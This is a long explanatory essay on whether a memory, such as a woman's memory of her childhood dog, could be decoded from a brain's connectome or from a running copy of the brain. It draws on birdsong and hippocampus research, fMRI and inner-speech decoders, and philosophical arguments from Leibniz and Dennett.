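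A map of HVC would be of little use here if the order of the song came from elsewhere. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), Trusel, Zuo and colleagues found that HVC can produce the complete sequence of syllables without its main inputs. Signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, allow the song to start but are not needed to move from one syllable to the next. When the researchers excited HVC neurons during a song, the bird skipped back to the beginning. UT Southwestern Medical Center's announcement of the study's publication in Nature, *Birds' songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026), compares the activity to falling dominoes.

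Anatomical evidence once seemed to contradict the idea of a chain. Recordings from pairs of HVC neurons showed that those projecting to RA rarely connect directly to each other, and some theorists proposed models without such connections. For *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network* (2017), Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues used an electron microscope to look for the connections in a block of HVC less than a fifth of a millimetre across.

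Kornfeld and colleagues followed the axons, or output fibres, of neurons that project to RA. Near the cell body, 115 of 121 connections were to inhibitory neurons and 4 were to other neurons projecting to RA. On pieces of axon that probably lay further from the cell body, 150 of 407 connections were to other neurons projecting to RA. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded from close neighbours, where connections between these neurons are rarest. Kornfeld and colleagues estimate that each neuron projecting to RA receives about 190 synapses from others of its kind.

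There are therefore enough connections for a chain, but a randomly connected network could have just as many. Kornfeld and colleagues did not know when any of the neurons fired, so they couldn't tell whether the connections run from earlier neurons to later ones. To find out, someone would have to record neurons while a bird sings and then map the connections among the same neurons. Because the connections are so spread out, this might require a block of tissue of 500 million cubic micrometres, compared with about 2 million in their study.

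This experiment was still a plan in November 2025, when five researchers discussed memory decoding at a neuroscience conference in San Diego. One of them guessed that HVC does not contain a chain (Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, 2025). The public database SyConn has a zebra finch connectome, but it covers Area X, another part of the bird's song system. *Circuits of Birdsong*, the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's description of a project to map these circuits, says it is unclear how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviours.

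### A map of a room

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is important for human memories of events. In rats it contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Together, the cells form something like a map of the rat's surroundings. When the rat enters a new environment, the same cells fire in new spots that seem unrelated to the old ones.

Seung extended his proposal to CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily with each other. He relied on a model in which chance determines which cells connect and learning changes only the strengths. Cells that fire in nearby spots are often active together, so the connections between them grow stronger. In symbols, the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i is

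Wᵢⱼ ∝ Cᵢⱼ Σₘ K(|xᵢᵐ − xⱼᵐ|)

where xᵢᵐ is the spot at which cell i fires in environment m. K is a function that gets smaller as the distance between the two spots increases, and the sum adds up the contributions from every environment the rat has learned.

If a rat has spent its whole life in one cage, the sum has only one term. The observer can arrange the cells on a sheet of paper so that strongly connected cells are close together. Each cell's position on the paper then predicts where in the cage the rat is when that cell fires. The calculation is like the one for birdsong, except that it has two dimensions instead of one and the directions of the connections don't matter.

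In a rat that knows several places, the strength of each connection combines contributions from several maps, and the observer has to separate them. Seung left this problem for future research. It would probably be harder to solve for Marta, who has known thousands of rooms.

Real CA3 tissue may suit the method better than people once thought. Sammons and colleagues (2024) found far more connections between CA3 cells than earlier estimates suggested, though they did not try to recover a map from those connections. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes whole brain emulation, chose their paper for a journal club on memory decoding.

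Even a perfect result would leave the observer with an incomplete map. The method relies only on distances, which stay the same if the map is rotated or flipped. She would know which cells fire at nearby spots, but not which of them fire by the door. Knowing where three of the cells fire would fix this, provided the three spots were not in a straight line, but she could learn that only by watching a rat. She also couldn't tell from the map whether the place was a cage or a kitchen.

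A similar limit applies to reading birdsong from wiring. The direction of the synapses in the HVC chain shows the observer the order in which its neurons fire, so she would not mistake the song for its reverse. But the chain alone doesn't show which sounds those neurons produce. Two finches with completely different songs could have identical chains in HVC and differ only in how those chains connect to RA.

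An observer might be able to work out the sounds of a bird's song from its anatomy. One speaker in the San Diego discussion imagined a program that converts images of the entire song pathway into an MP3 file. It would find the order in HVC, follow the connections through RA to the vocal muscles, and work out which sound each set of muscles makes. The muscles would serve as reference points that the observer could recognise without ever hearing the bird. She would also need accurate rules for each stage, so this would be closer to running part of the copy than to reading a wiring diagram.

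This approach works for songs because a song is a series of movements, which a memory of Rufus is not. If a method like Seung's showed that one group of cells in Marta's cortex has strong links to another, the observer might correctly conclude that Marta associates two things. But the same pattern could come from a memory of a dog and a postman or of a cat and a milkman.

### Do neurons wire up as the method assumes?

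Seung's method only works if neurons with related functions connect in a predictable way. The best evidence that they do comes from the MICrONS project's study of a mouse's visual cortex. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, describes how researchers showed the mouse natural and artificial scenes and recorded the responses of roughly 75,000 neurons. They then imaged the same cubic millimetre of brain with an electron microscope, found about half a billion synapses, and matched the recorded neurons to those traced in the images.

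*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) used these data to compare the responses of connected and unconnected neurons. Because nearby neurons have more opportunities to connect, the study also compared connected pairs with pairs whose branches came close enough to connect but didn't. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, both within a cortical area and between areas.

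To find out what kind of similarity mattered, the researchers trained a computer model to predict each neuron's responses. They used it to separate the feature a neuron prefers, such as a particular pattern, from the part of the visual field it covers. Only similarity in preferred features predicted connections better than physical closeness did. Neurons that received signals from the same cell also resembled each other more than a rule about pairs of neurons would predict. Seung had allowed for such complications and thought only a complete map would reveal them.

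This supports the idea that wiring contains information about function. But the rule is only a tendency, and many similar neurons don't connect. An observer also couldn't use it to work out what any neuron responds to most, which Ding and colleagues knew from the recordings. And the experiment was about vision in general, not something this mouse had learned.

In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) looked for the traces of a particular memory. They genetically altered mice so that neurons active while the mice learned an association would carry a lasting label. About a week later, they used three-dimensional electron microscopy to compare labelled and unlabelled cells along the pathway from CA3 to the neighbouring region CA1.

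Uytiepo and colleagues found no strong tendency for labelled cells in CA3 to connect to labelled cells in CA1. The simplest reading of Hebb's idea predicts such a tendency, because both groups had been active during learning. Labelled cells had instead gained connections through unusual terminals that each contact several receiving cells, whether or not those cells had been active during the learning. Some synapses had also grown larger, but only in certain places. Other changes included those in the cells' mitochondria, which supply energy, and in their contacts with astrocytes.

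Learning therefore leaves physical marks that a microscope can detect, but they don't form a pattern that would make a memory easy to find, at least in this pathway after one week. The CA3 model that Seung used concerns connections within CA3, which this experiment did not test, and the label may also have marked cells that were active at the time for other reasons. Still, an observer who assumed that the cells of a memory are the ones most heavily connected to each other might have picked the wrong cells.

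The researchers also needed the label to know which cells to examine. In an unlabelled mouse brain, they would have seen a mixture of large and small synapses from everything the mouse had ever done. A speaker in San Diego suggested using newer dyes that mark the synapses that changed during a chosen period. These would narrow the search considerably, but someone has to apply them while the animal is learning, and no one applied them to Marta's brain when she was six.

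### Memories inside the cell

Some researchers think at least part of memory is not in the wiring. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that animals must be able to store numbers, most fully in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), written with Adam Philip King. A desert ant that wanders in search of food can walk straight home, so it must keep track of how far it has gone and in which direction. Gallistel thinks synaptic strengths are a poor way to store such numbers. Many different experiences can change the same synapse, and it is hard to see how the brain could later recover one particular distance from the synapse's strength. He suspects that brains store numbers in molecules inside neurons, as computers store them in memory registers. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has drawn on this possibility to argue that a map of connections may be a poor basis for emulating a mind.

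One experiment gives some support to the idea that some memories are stored inside neurons rather than in synapses. Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to time movements. They trained individual cells to pause in their firing at a particular delay after a signal. Because they delivered the signal directly to the fibres that feed the cell, no network of other neurons seemed able to measure the delay. The cell itself had apparently learned how long to wait. In *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, a proposal for rewarding research on memory and brain preservation, Hayworth accepts this as a possible exception to the view that synapses store memories.

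Hayworth favours synapses because several memory systems seem to share one mechanism. In the hippocampus, cortex, amygdala and striatum, learning appears to strengthen or weaken synapses on dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many neurons receive signals. When such a synapse strengthens, its spine gets bigger, and an electron microscope can show the difference. He considers this evidence compelling but far from conclusive.

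The exception also seems narrower than Gallistel's theory requires. A Purkinje cell that has learned to wait a fifth of a second stores one number, which affects the animal only through the cell's connections to other cells. Even if Marta's neurons contain such molecules, those molecules alone probably couldn't explain why the word "terrier" reminds her of Rufus, because that requires signals to pass from some cells to others. Both views can therefore be partly right, with the wiring determining which cells take part in a memory and molecules affecting what each cell does.

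Synapses could also store memories without any visible change in shape. Another speaker in San Diego pointed out that the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, shows no obvious structural sign of learning. The next place to look would be the receptors in each synapse, which determine how strongly a signal affects the receiving cell.

A perfect copy would include all these receptors and molecules, but the observer would still need a way to interpret them. Seung's method starts with a rule that connects wiring to function, but nobody has a comparable rule for translating the molecules inside a neuron into a distance or a delay.

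### A prize for reading a memory

Kenneth Hayworth now runs Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 for the first demonstration that someone can decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. When Brain Inspired covered the prize in 2023, the rules also allowed a "learned function", such as a skill. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, which helps to run the competition, called the Memory Decoding Challenge, four papers each won $25,000 in November 2025 for progress towards this goal. Nobody had won the main prize by then.

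The organisers have not settled what makes a memory non-trivial, though Hayworth's proposal gives the example of a mouse that has learned to fear a sound. The San Diego discussion, held at the same event as the awards, was supposed to help settle the question. Middlebrooks (2025), in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, names the five panellists: Michał Januszewski and Sven Dorkenwald, who work on reconstructing connectomes; Helene Schmidt, who studies the wiring of the hippocampus; Andrew Payne, who runs a nonprofit that builds mapping tools; and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation.

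An audience member proposed the very simple case of a hungry fly, which will learn to stop extending its proboscis to sugar if a bitter taste always follows. The pathway is only about five synapses long, and he guessed that he could find the structural basis of the change within three months. A panellist agreed that this would count as decoding, but doubted that it would impress friends at dinner. Decoding whether a mouse had learned to turn left or right in a maze might impress them more, although the answer would be a single bit, so anyone could guess it correctly half the time.

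Several speakers therefore wanted to measure how many bits of memory could be read from the wiring. In one proposed experiment, each animal would learn its own set of associations, for instance that tones A and B together are good but A and C together are bad. The researchers would then predict from the wiring what each animal had learned. With ten associations, each equally likely to be good or bad, someone guessing would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts. Schmidt proposed a version in which each mouse would learn to visit the stations of an obstacle course, with a bridge, stairs and a treadmill, in a different order.

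These designs are safer than simply comparing a trained mouse with an untrained one, where researchers could easily mistake an unrelated difference for a memory. Two brain maps differ for many reasons besides memory, including mapping errors, and one panellist wondered whether the time of day when each brain was preserved might matter too. If the predictions are right for many animals that learned different things, the researchers must have found something related to what the animals learned, even if they can't explain the other differences.

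But in most of these experiments, the decoder chooses from a short list of possible answers. The researchers know that the mouse learned some order of stations and only have to identify which one. An observer studying Marta's brain has no such list and doesn't know whether a given group of synapses concerns a dog, a song or the taste of liver. A result that won the prize would show that wiring contains a memory and that people can extract it when they know what kind of memory to look for, which is a weaker ability than reading.

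One questioner in Brain Inspired's recording asked whether it would be cheating to record the neurons' activity first. She could not see how anyone would decode a memory without some idea of what each neuron represents. A panellist agreed completely. He said researchers can sometimes manage without recordings in a fly, because so many of its neurons are close to the senses or the muscles. For memories further from the senses and muscles, he said, they would need experiments that link the neurons to behaviour.

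Another audience member suggested a test that uses as little outside knowledge as possible. Researchers would record ten place cells in an animal, map the connections among them, and give the decoder the firing location of only one. If the decoder could predict where the other nine fire, the wiring must contain the layout of the room. One known cell would not be quite enough for Seung's method, because the map could still rotate or flip around that spot. With two or three known cells, the test would measure how much the wiring adds to the known locations, without depending on anyone's opinion about what is trivial.

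The panellists expected someone to decode a non-trivial memory within about five years, and some thought it might take only two years. Paul Middlebrooks, who chaired the discussion, guessed more than thirty. He and the panellists may have had different achievements in mind. The optimists mostly mentioned birdsong and mice in mazes, and one speaker said nobody was going to decode a human's memory of childhood.

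Neuroscientists as a whole seem more cautious than the panel. In their survey, which showed majority support for the synaptic view of memory, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked how likely it was that anyone could ever extract a memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. The median answer was about 40%. So a person can believe that Marta's memory of Rufus is stored in her synapses and still doubt that anybody could extract it from them.

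## What would it take to read a copy that is running?

Neuroscientists who doubt that anyone could read a memory from a still brain might be more hopeful about a running one. In a running copy of Marta's brain, an observer could record every signal, which nobody can do in a living animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet captures every electrical pulse from even 90% of the neurons in any species' brain at once. The observer could also talk to the copy and replay any moment. For example, she could save the copy's state, show the copy a photograph of a terrier, then restore the state and show it a photograph of a cat. If she kept the simulated noise the same, any difference in activity would come from the photographs.

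### Asking the copy what it remembers

The copy's answer to a question about childhood pets is testimony, so it will have the same errors and omissions as Marta's own.

Some of these errors don't matter here. Suppose Rufus bit a milkman, and Marta remembers a postman only because her brother always told the story that way. "Postman" is wrong about the event, but it accurately describes her memory, which is what the observer wants to know about.

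Marta can also misreport the memory itself. If someone asks what colour collar Rufus wore, she might guess red because it seems likely, and sincerely believe she remembers it. She might leave out the bite because she was fond of him. She might know exactly how he smelled but have no words for it. A listener can't tell that any of these answers differs from what her brain has stored.

The observer can restore the saved state before each question, which helps a little because talking about a memory can change it. She can also ask about the collar in many ways and distrust an answer that varies with the wording. But a guess can be as stable as a memory, so to tell them apart she would have to look at the activity that produced the answer and know what it meant.

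Still, the observer can pair each answer with a recording of the brain that gave it, and researchers build decoders from such pairs.

### How researchers build a decoder

Many decoding programs use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels, each two or three millimetres across. A voxel contains a great many neurons, and its oxygen level lags a few seconds behind their activity.

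*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the method with an imaginary experiment in which people look at stripes that tilt one way or the other. In outline, the researchers would do the following.

1. Record the person's brain activity many times, noting the tilt of the stripes each time.
2. Choose a region of the brain. If it has N voxels, each recording gives N numbers, x₁ to x_N.
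3. Use some of the recordings to find weights, w₁ to w_N, and a constant b, such that w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N + b is positive for one tilt and negative for the other.
4. Apply the same weights to the remaining recordings and count how often they give the right tilt.
5. Repeat with a different set of recordings held back each time, and average the results.

The known tilts are the anchors. As in Seung's check on wiring diagrams, testing on held-back data guards against a fit by luck.

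A decoder that chooses between two answers would reveal little of Marta's memories. To get open-ended results, researchers replace the two labels with a long list of numbers, called features, that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar features. The researchers fit a mapping between features and brain activity, and a program then searches for the words that best match a new recording.

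### Decoding a story

NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes a decoder of this kind, built by a team led by Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The team used these recordings to fit a model of each person's brain that predicts its response to any sequence of words. When the program decodes a new recording, it uses a language model to generate possible continuations of the text and keeps those whose predicted responses are closest to the recorded ones.

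The decoder recovered some exact words, but more often only the gist. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It also worked, though less precisely, when people heard no speech. The team could use it to tell which of five short stories a person was imagining telling, and it produced general descriptions of the events in silent films that people watched.

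Training a decoder takes many hours of recordings because each person's brain is different. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people, and found that more hours per person improved decoding more than additional people did. The observer could record as many hours as she liked by playing stories to the copy.

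### Describing what someone sees or recalls

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded pictures instead of speech. Six people each spent about 17 hours in the experiment, watching 2,180 short videos and later recalling some of them. Other people had written 20 captions for each video. Horikawa used a language model to turn the captions into features, then trained a decoder to predict these features from brain activity.

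To describe a new video, his program starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it over 100 rounds. In each round, it changes, adds or removes words, using a second language model to suggest words that fit the context. It then keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the brain.

Horikawa then tested whether the finished description could identify the right video among 100. It did so about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When people closed their eyes and recalled a video, accuracy was nearly 40% for those whose recall decoded best. Horikawa had not trained the decoder on recall or on any of the 72 test videos.

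In the recall test, people read a description of the video before recalling it, so the decoder might have been picking up what they had just read. Horikawa checked this by decoding the activity from the reading period, and for most people the results were much closer to chance.

This is more encouraging for the observer than a decoder of heard speech, because recall is what she wants to read. It also suggests that she wouldn't need an anchor for every memory. The decoder could describe videos that weren't in its training data because they combined familiar things in new ways. If the observer trained a decoder on enough films of dogs, uniforms and bites, it might describe Marta's memory of the postman without any training data about Rufus, though it probably couldn't produce his name.

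### How much the language model adds

A fluent sentence may come more from the language model than from the brain. Given only "dog", "postman" and "bite", a language model will write that the dog bit the postman, even if the person remembers the postman biting the dog.

Horikawa tested for this by shuffling the words of his descriptions. Features of the original descriptions matched the decoded features better than those of every full shuffle, and better than those of nearly all versions in which only the nouns changed places. If the brain activity determined only which words to use, the original and shuffled versions should have matched about equally well. He also trained a decoder on shuffled captions, with everything else the same. It produced jumbled strings of mostly appropriate words, which the language model failed to turn into sentences. So the language model did not create the order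 by itself, although the search worked badly without its suggestions.

These tests are good but not quite conclusive. The videos came from the web and mostly showed ordinary events, so the decoder could have learned which arrangements are typical. Horikawa says he would need unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog, to find out. He calls the output a translation shaped by the captions and models he chose, not a pure readout of the brain.

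Image decoders have the same problem. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, researchers train them by mapping brain activity to the features that a computer model of vision computes from each picture. If another program generates an image from the decoded features, it has to fill in whatever those features leave out, and could give Rufus a collar that Marta never pictured.

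*High-level visual representations in the human brain* found that a language model's features for a caption predict how higher visual areas respond to the matching scene. This doesn't prove that the brain uses the same code for seeing a dog and reading about one. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out that people may picture a scene when they read about it, or describe it to themselves when they see it. Either habit would make the brain activity for seeing and reading overlap, even without a shared code.

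### Using other people's brains as a guide

The Texas team found that a decoder trained on one person failed on another. We would expect this if the decoder had learned only what each voxel in the first person's brain responds to, for example that voxel 4,017 responds to stories about driving. The same voxel in another brain may do something different.

Researchers can get round this by aligning two brains. They show both people the same films or play them the same stories, and look for parts of one brain whose activity rises and falls with parts of the other. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, set out the arithmetic. Let X be the features of a story at each moment, R the responses of a well-studied person and G the responses of a new person. The researchers fit two mappings:

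R ≈ Xβ and G ≈ Rγ.

The first, β, needs hours of recordings, but only from the well-studied person. The second, γ, comes from the material both people heard or saw. Substituting one into the other gives

G ≈ Xβγ,

which predicts the new person's responses to any story. If a voxel in Marta's brain follows the "dog" voxels in other people's brains throughout a film, it probably responds to dogs as well.

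Tang and Huth tested how much detail this recovers in four people. They used 20 to 24 minutes of recordings from each new person and compared the result with a model trained on five hours of that person's own data. The broad map of which regions respond to which topics was similar. For finer detail, they listed the 20 words, out of 10,470, that each model predicted would excite a given voxel most. The lists could overlap by more than 10%, compared with 0.19% by chance, but that is still perhaps only two or three words in 20.

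*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), an earlier study of three people, transferred the decoder itself from one person to another. A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own recordings produced text whose meaning matched the real story at 15.3 standard deviations above chance. Decoders borrowed from the other two people scored 9.2 after 70 minutes of shared stories and 8.3 after 70 minutes of shared silent films. With the films, the researchers could decode a story from someone's brain without first recording that person's response to any words.

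Alignment would help the observer read the parts of Marta's mind that resemble other people's. The observer could borrow decoders for "dog", "bite" and "frightened", but not for Rufus in particular, because nobody else in the study would have met him.

### Is the brain only sending signals?

On Conscious Entities, Hankins raises an objection that applies to mind reading in general. He thinks researchers simply take some brain function that a person can control and use it to send deliberate signals.

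A person can steer some systems by imagining things, using her brain much as she would use a remote control. In *Voluntary control of semantic neural representations by imagery with conflicting visual stimulation*, four epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains saw pictures that a computer chose by decoding their brain activity.

The decoder of heard stories fits less well, since listeners aren't trying to communicate anything. But people could stop it from recovering the story they were hearing by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

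The best test of Hankins's objection comes from research on inner speech, the talking that many people do in their heads. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who had lost most or all of their intelligible speech through motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. Surgeons had implanted tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. Silent words produced much the same patterns of brain activity as attempts to speak aloud, but weaker.

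Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder transcribed them. The decoder had been trained on up to an hour of imagined sentences from each person, plus earlier recordings of them trying to speak. With a vocabulary of 50 words, its word error rates (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the true sentence) were 14%, 24% and 33%. When two people tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

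The participants were still signalling, because they were imagining sentences on request. Kunz and colleagues therefore also gave them tasks that encourage inner speech without mentioning it. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions from her speech area while she waited, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not decode them when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the same movements as a drawing of connected lines. A second participant's results were similar but weaker.

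In another task, two participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. Kunz and colleagues had limited the language model to number words and made it select each one independently of the words around it, so that it couldn't produce this pattern by itself.

Hankins's objection doesn't apply to these experiments, because the decoder picked up counting that the participants were doing for their own purposes, not to send a message. Kunz and colleagues worried enough about accidental mind reading to build a lock that kept the decoder off until the user silently said a keyword.

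However, the participants had all helped to train the decoder, and it did much worse with freer thoughts. Kunz and colleagues asked people to think about a favourite film quotation, for example, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking in words, but its sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish these sentences because they couldn't tell whether the output reflected what the participants had thought.

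Better recordings would solve some of this. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports identifying the right word out of 50 in 20% of cases with sensors outside the head, compared with 39.5% in earlier work with an implanted electrode. Averaging several responses to the same word quickly improved the result, which suggests that much of the problem was noise. An observer of a running copy would have no sensor noise and could repeat any moment exactly.

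The observer would still have trouble finding where a thought begins. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* notes that continuous decoding is harder for silent speech because no outward behaviour marks its start. A passing thought of Rufus would have no such marker either.

All of these decoders need cooperation at some stage. The copy would find it harder to refuse, because it can't stop its brain from responding to what it hears, and the observer can rewind it if it starts naming animals to resist. But the decoders all read activity, and most of Marta's memories are inactive at any given moment. If the copy isn't thinking about Rufus, a decoder can't detect its memories of him. The observer would have to prompt the copy to recall him, perhaps by playing a bark, and then decode the recall before the copy says anything. That would go beyond listening to its testimony,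 but the observer would need to know or guess which prompts to try.

### Information the brain doesn't use

Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By their argument, even if a decoder passes every test and finds "brown terrier" in some region of Marta's brain, this is not strong evidence that the region represents a brown terrier.

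For example, when Marta looks at a photograph of Rufus, the signals leaving her eyes contain all the visual information her brain can use. A good enough decoder could learn to recognise Rufus from those signals alone. But the eyes of a stranger who has never heard of Rufus would send much the same signals. The decoder would be recognising Rufus from the output of the eyes, which store no memory of him or any other dog.

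Defenders of the dictum reply that they use only simple decoders, which add up weighted signals, as in the experiment with the stripes. A single neuron does something similar with its inputs, so another part of the brain could extract whatever a simple decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues answer that even simple decoders are greedy, meaning they use any difference between the recordings, whether or not the brain uses it.

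One example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to lines of particular tilts. Researchers can decode a line's tilt from V1 with fMRI, even though neurons that respond most to the same tilt sit together in columns too small for fMRI to separate. Nobody is sure why this works. Some voxels, the small volumes that fMRI measures, may contain slightly more neurons for one tilt, or the decoder may rely on unevenness in V1's map of the visual field or on responses to the edges of the picture. So even where the brain represents the information, the decoder may be extracting it in some other way.

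Decoding can also point to the wrong region. Most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder identified the direction correctly 86% of the time from V1 and 65% of the time from MT. Decoding can fail to find information that is present. In some areas of the monkey brain, recordings from single neurons clearly showed whose face the animal was seeing, but fMRI decoding did not detect it.

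A perfect running copy would remove the problems caused by coarse voxels. But decoders would still use any signal that improved their predictions, relevant or not, and with data from every neuron they would have far more such signals to use.

Successful decoding also leaves the form of the information uncertain. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the "brain" stored numbers in binary and the decoder read them using decimal features. This worked because each binary number corresponds to a decimal one. Someone who saw only that the decoder worked might have thought the brain stored numbers in decimal. Similarly, Horikawa's decoder can turn Marta's memory into English without showing that anything in her brain resembles an English caption.

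Comparing the activity with behaviour gives better evidence. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged the shapes of objects. Researchers could decode the shapes from early visual areas and from a later one, but decoding was better when people answered correctly only in the later area. This suggests that the later area guides the answer. Ritchie and colleagues still don't think this is enough evidence, because a region's activity can correlate with the information that guides behaviour without the brain using that activity.

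To find out, the observer has to intervene. She could replay the moment when the copy recalls Rufus, replace the pattern she reads as "brown" with the one she reads as "black", and leave everything else unchanged. If the copy now says that Rufus was black, something in the pattern affected its answer. Researchers ran the same test on a language model when they swapped soccer for rugby.

Even so, changing the signals from the eyes could make the copy call a dog in a photograph black, which wouldn't show that the eyes represent dogs. The observer should therefore test the same pattern in several situations. If the pattern stands for the colour of the remembered dog, swapping it should change which photograph the copy picks out as Rufus as well as what it says about him, and it should still change what the copy says when its eyes are shut. If nothing changes, the pattern may be irrelevant, or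 another group of cells may hold the same information.

### What the observer needs

The ways decoders fail suggest that the observer needs six things to read Marta's memory properly. A perfect running copy supplies some of them.

| Requirement | What it involves | Does the copy supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The right physical variables | Knowing whether spikes, peptides, astrocytes or something else carries the memory | It includes them all, but the observer must find out which matter |
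| The right units | Knowing which cells and stretches of time to treat as one pattern | No |
| Anchors | Known links between patterns and things outside the brain | Yes, for anything she can show the copy or it can report |
| A mapping that holds beyond the training cases | Decoding memories that nobody used to train the decoder | No, but it supplies endless new cases for testing |
| A compact account | A short explanation of how the patterns work | No |
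| Causal checks | Changing a pattern and seeing whether the predicted effect follows | Yes, once she knows what to change |

The first requirement is easier to meet with a running copy than with a still one. Zanichelli and colleagues think only modelling and experiment can show which biological details matter, and the observer could do the experiments on a running copy. For example, she could hold the astrocytes steady and see whether the copy still remembers Rufus. If it doesn't, the astrocytes matter, although she won't yet know whether they carry the memory or only keep the neurons working.

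The copy already gives her the state of every cell, so recording more won't by itself show her the right units. A word in Marta's memory might correspond to a group of cells scattered across the cortex, or to the order in which they fire. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so she needs some idea of what to look for.

A compact account would be useful even though decoders already work without one, because someone who doesn't know why a decoder works can't say when it will stop working. For example, nobody is sure what fMRI decoders of tilted lines rely on, so it is hard to predict how they would do with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

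This matters most for old and private memories. Horikawa could check his descriptions of recalled videos because he had the videos, and people had watched them recently. Nobody has a video of Rufus biting the postman, so if the decoder describes a brown terrier and the copy says he was black, the observer can't look up the answer. She can run causal checks, and she can test the decoder on childhood events recorded in photographs or letters. If it does well on those, and she understands why, she has good reason to believe its description of Rufus.

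## Does a brain's structure settle what its states mean and feel like?

Even an observer who met all six requirements could read only what the record of the brain contains. So far we have assumed that something inside Marta's brain makes her memory a memory of Rufus, so a complete enough record of her brain must include it. Many philosophers disagree. Some think that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the skull, and others think no physical record could include what the state feels like.

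### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive. If someone enlarged it until people could walk around inside, as in a mill, they would see parts pushing on other parts, but "we will never find anything to explain a perception" (translation quoted in Duncan, *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*). Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

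Scholars disagree about how he got from the mill to this conclusion. Some take him to mean that moving parts can't explain perception, according to Duncan, while others think he relied on the unity of the person who perceives. (*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth.)

If the argument is about explanation, the visitor may be describing the brain at the wrong level. Suppose someone enlarged the cash register that Marr used to illustrate his three levels. A visitor who walked among its wheels wouldn't find addition, yet the register adds. To see that it does, she would have to know that each wheel stands for a decimal digit and that a full turn of one wheel moves the next. Similarly, someone who walked through Marta's brain and found no perception might be looking at the right parts without knowing what they do together.

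This reply seems right but incomplete. A wheel in the register stands for seven pence only because people use the register to count money. Nobody uses Marta's brain that way, so something else must make its states stand for things, and it may be outside the mill.

The reply is also weaker against the argument from unity. When Marta met Rufus, she saw his brown coat and heard his bark together. It isn't obvious that describing separate parts, at any level, would explain why one person experiences both. Leibniz's word "perception" covers both what a state is about and what it feels like, and the two may need different answers.

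### What a readable belief would have to be

The simplest way for a brain to contain beliefs would be to store them as sentences in a private code. Daniel Dennett considered this idea in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981).

He describes Sam, an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are bad and be helping his son out of loyalty, or he may love his son too much to see that they are bad. Either way, he will say until he dies that they are good. A brain scientist might try to settle the matter by matching Sam's brain states to the beliefs he openly admits, learning the code, and using it to read any belief he hides.

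For this to work, Dennett argues, the writing in Sam's brain would have to meet six conditions.

1. It has a grammar, so that someone who knows the vocabulary and the rules can read sentences she has never met before.
2. Some physical test can tell different sentences apart. They might differ in location or voltage instead of shape.
3. The differences are plain enough for a practical device to detect.
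4. The sentences fit what the person says and does, and what has happened to him.
5. Something in the brain reads the sentences and uses them to control behaviour.
6. The sentences are mostly consistent with each other.

The fifth condition rules out codes that only a scientist can use. Dennett mentions a signal in the locust's nervous system that accurately tracks the position of its wings. When researchers replaced the signal with random input, the locust flew just as well. Ritchie and colleagues similarly warn researchers who decode brain scans not to assume that the brain uses all the information they can decode.

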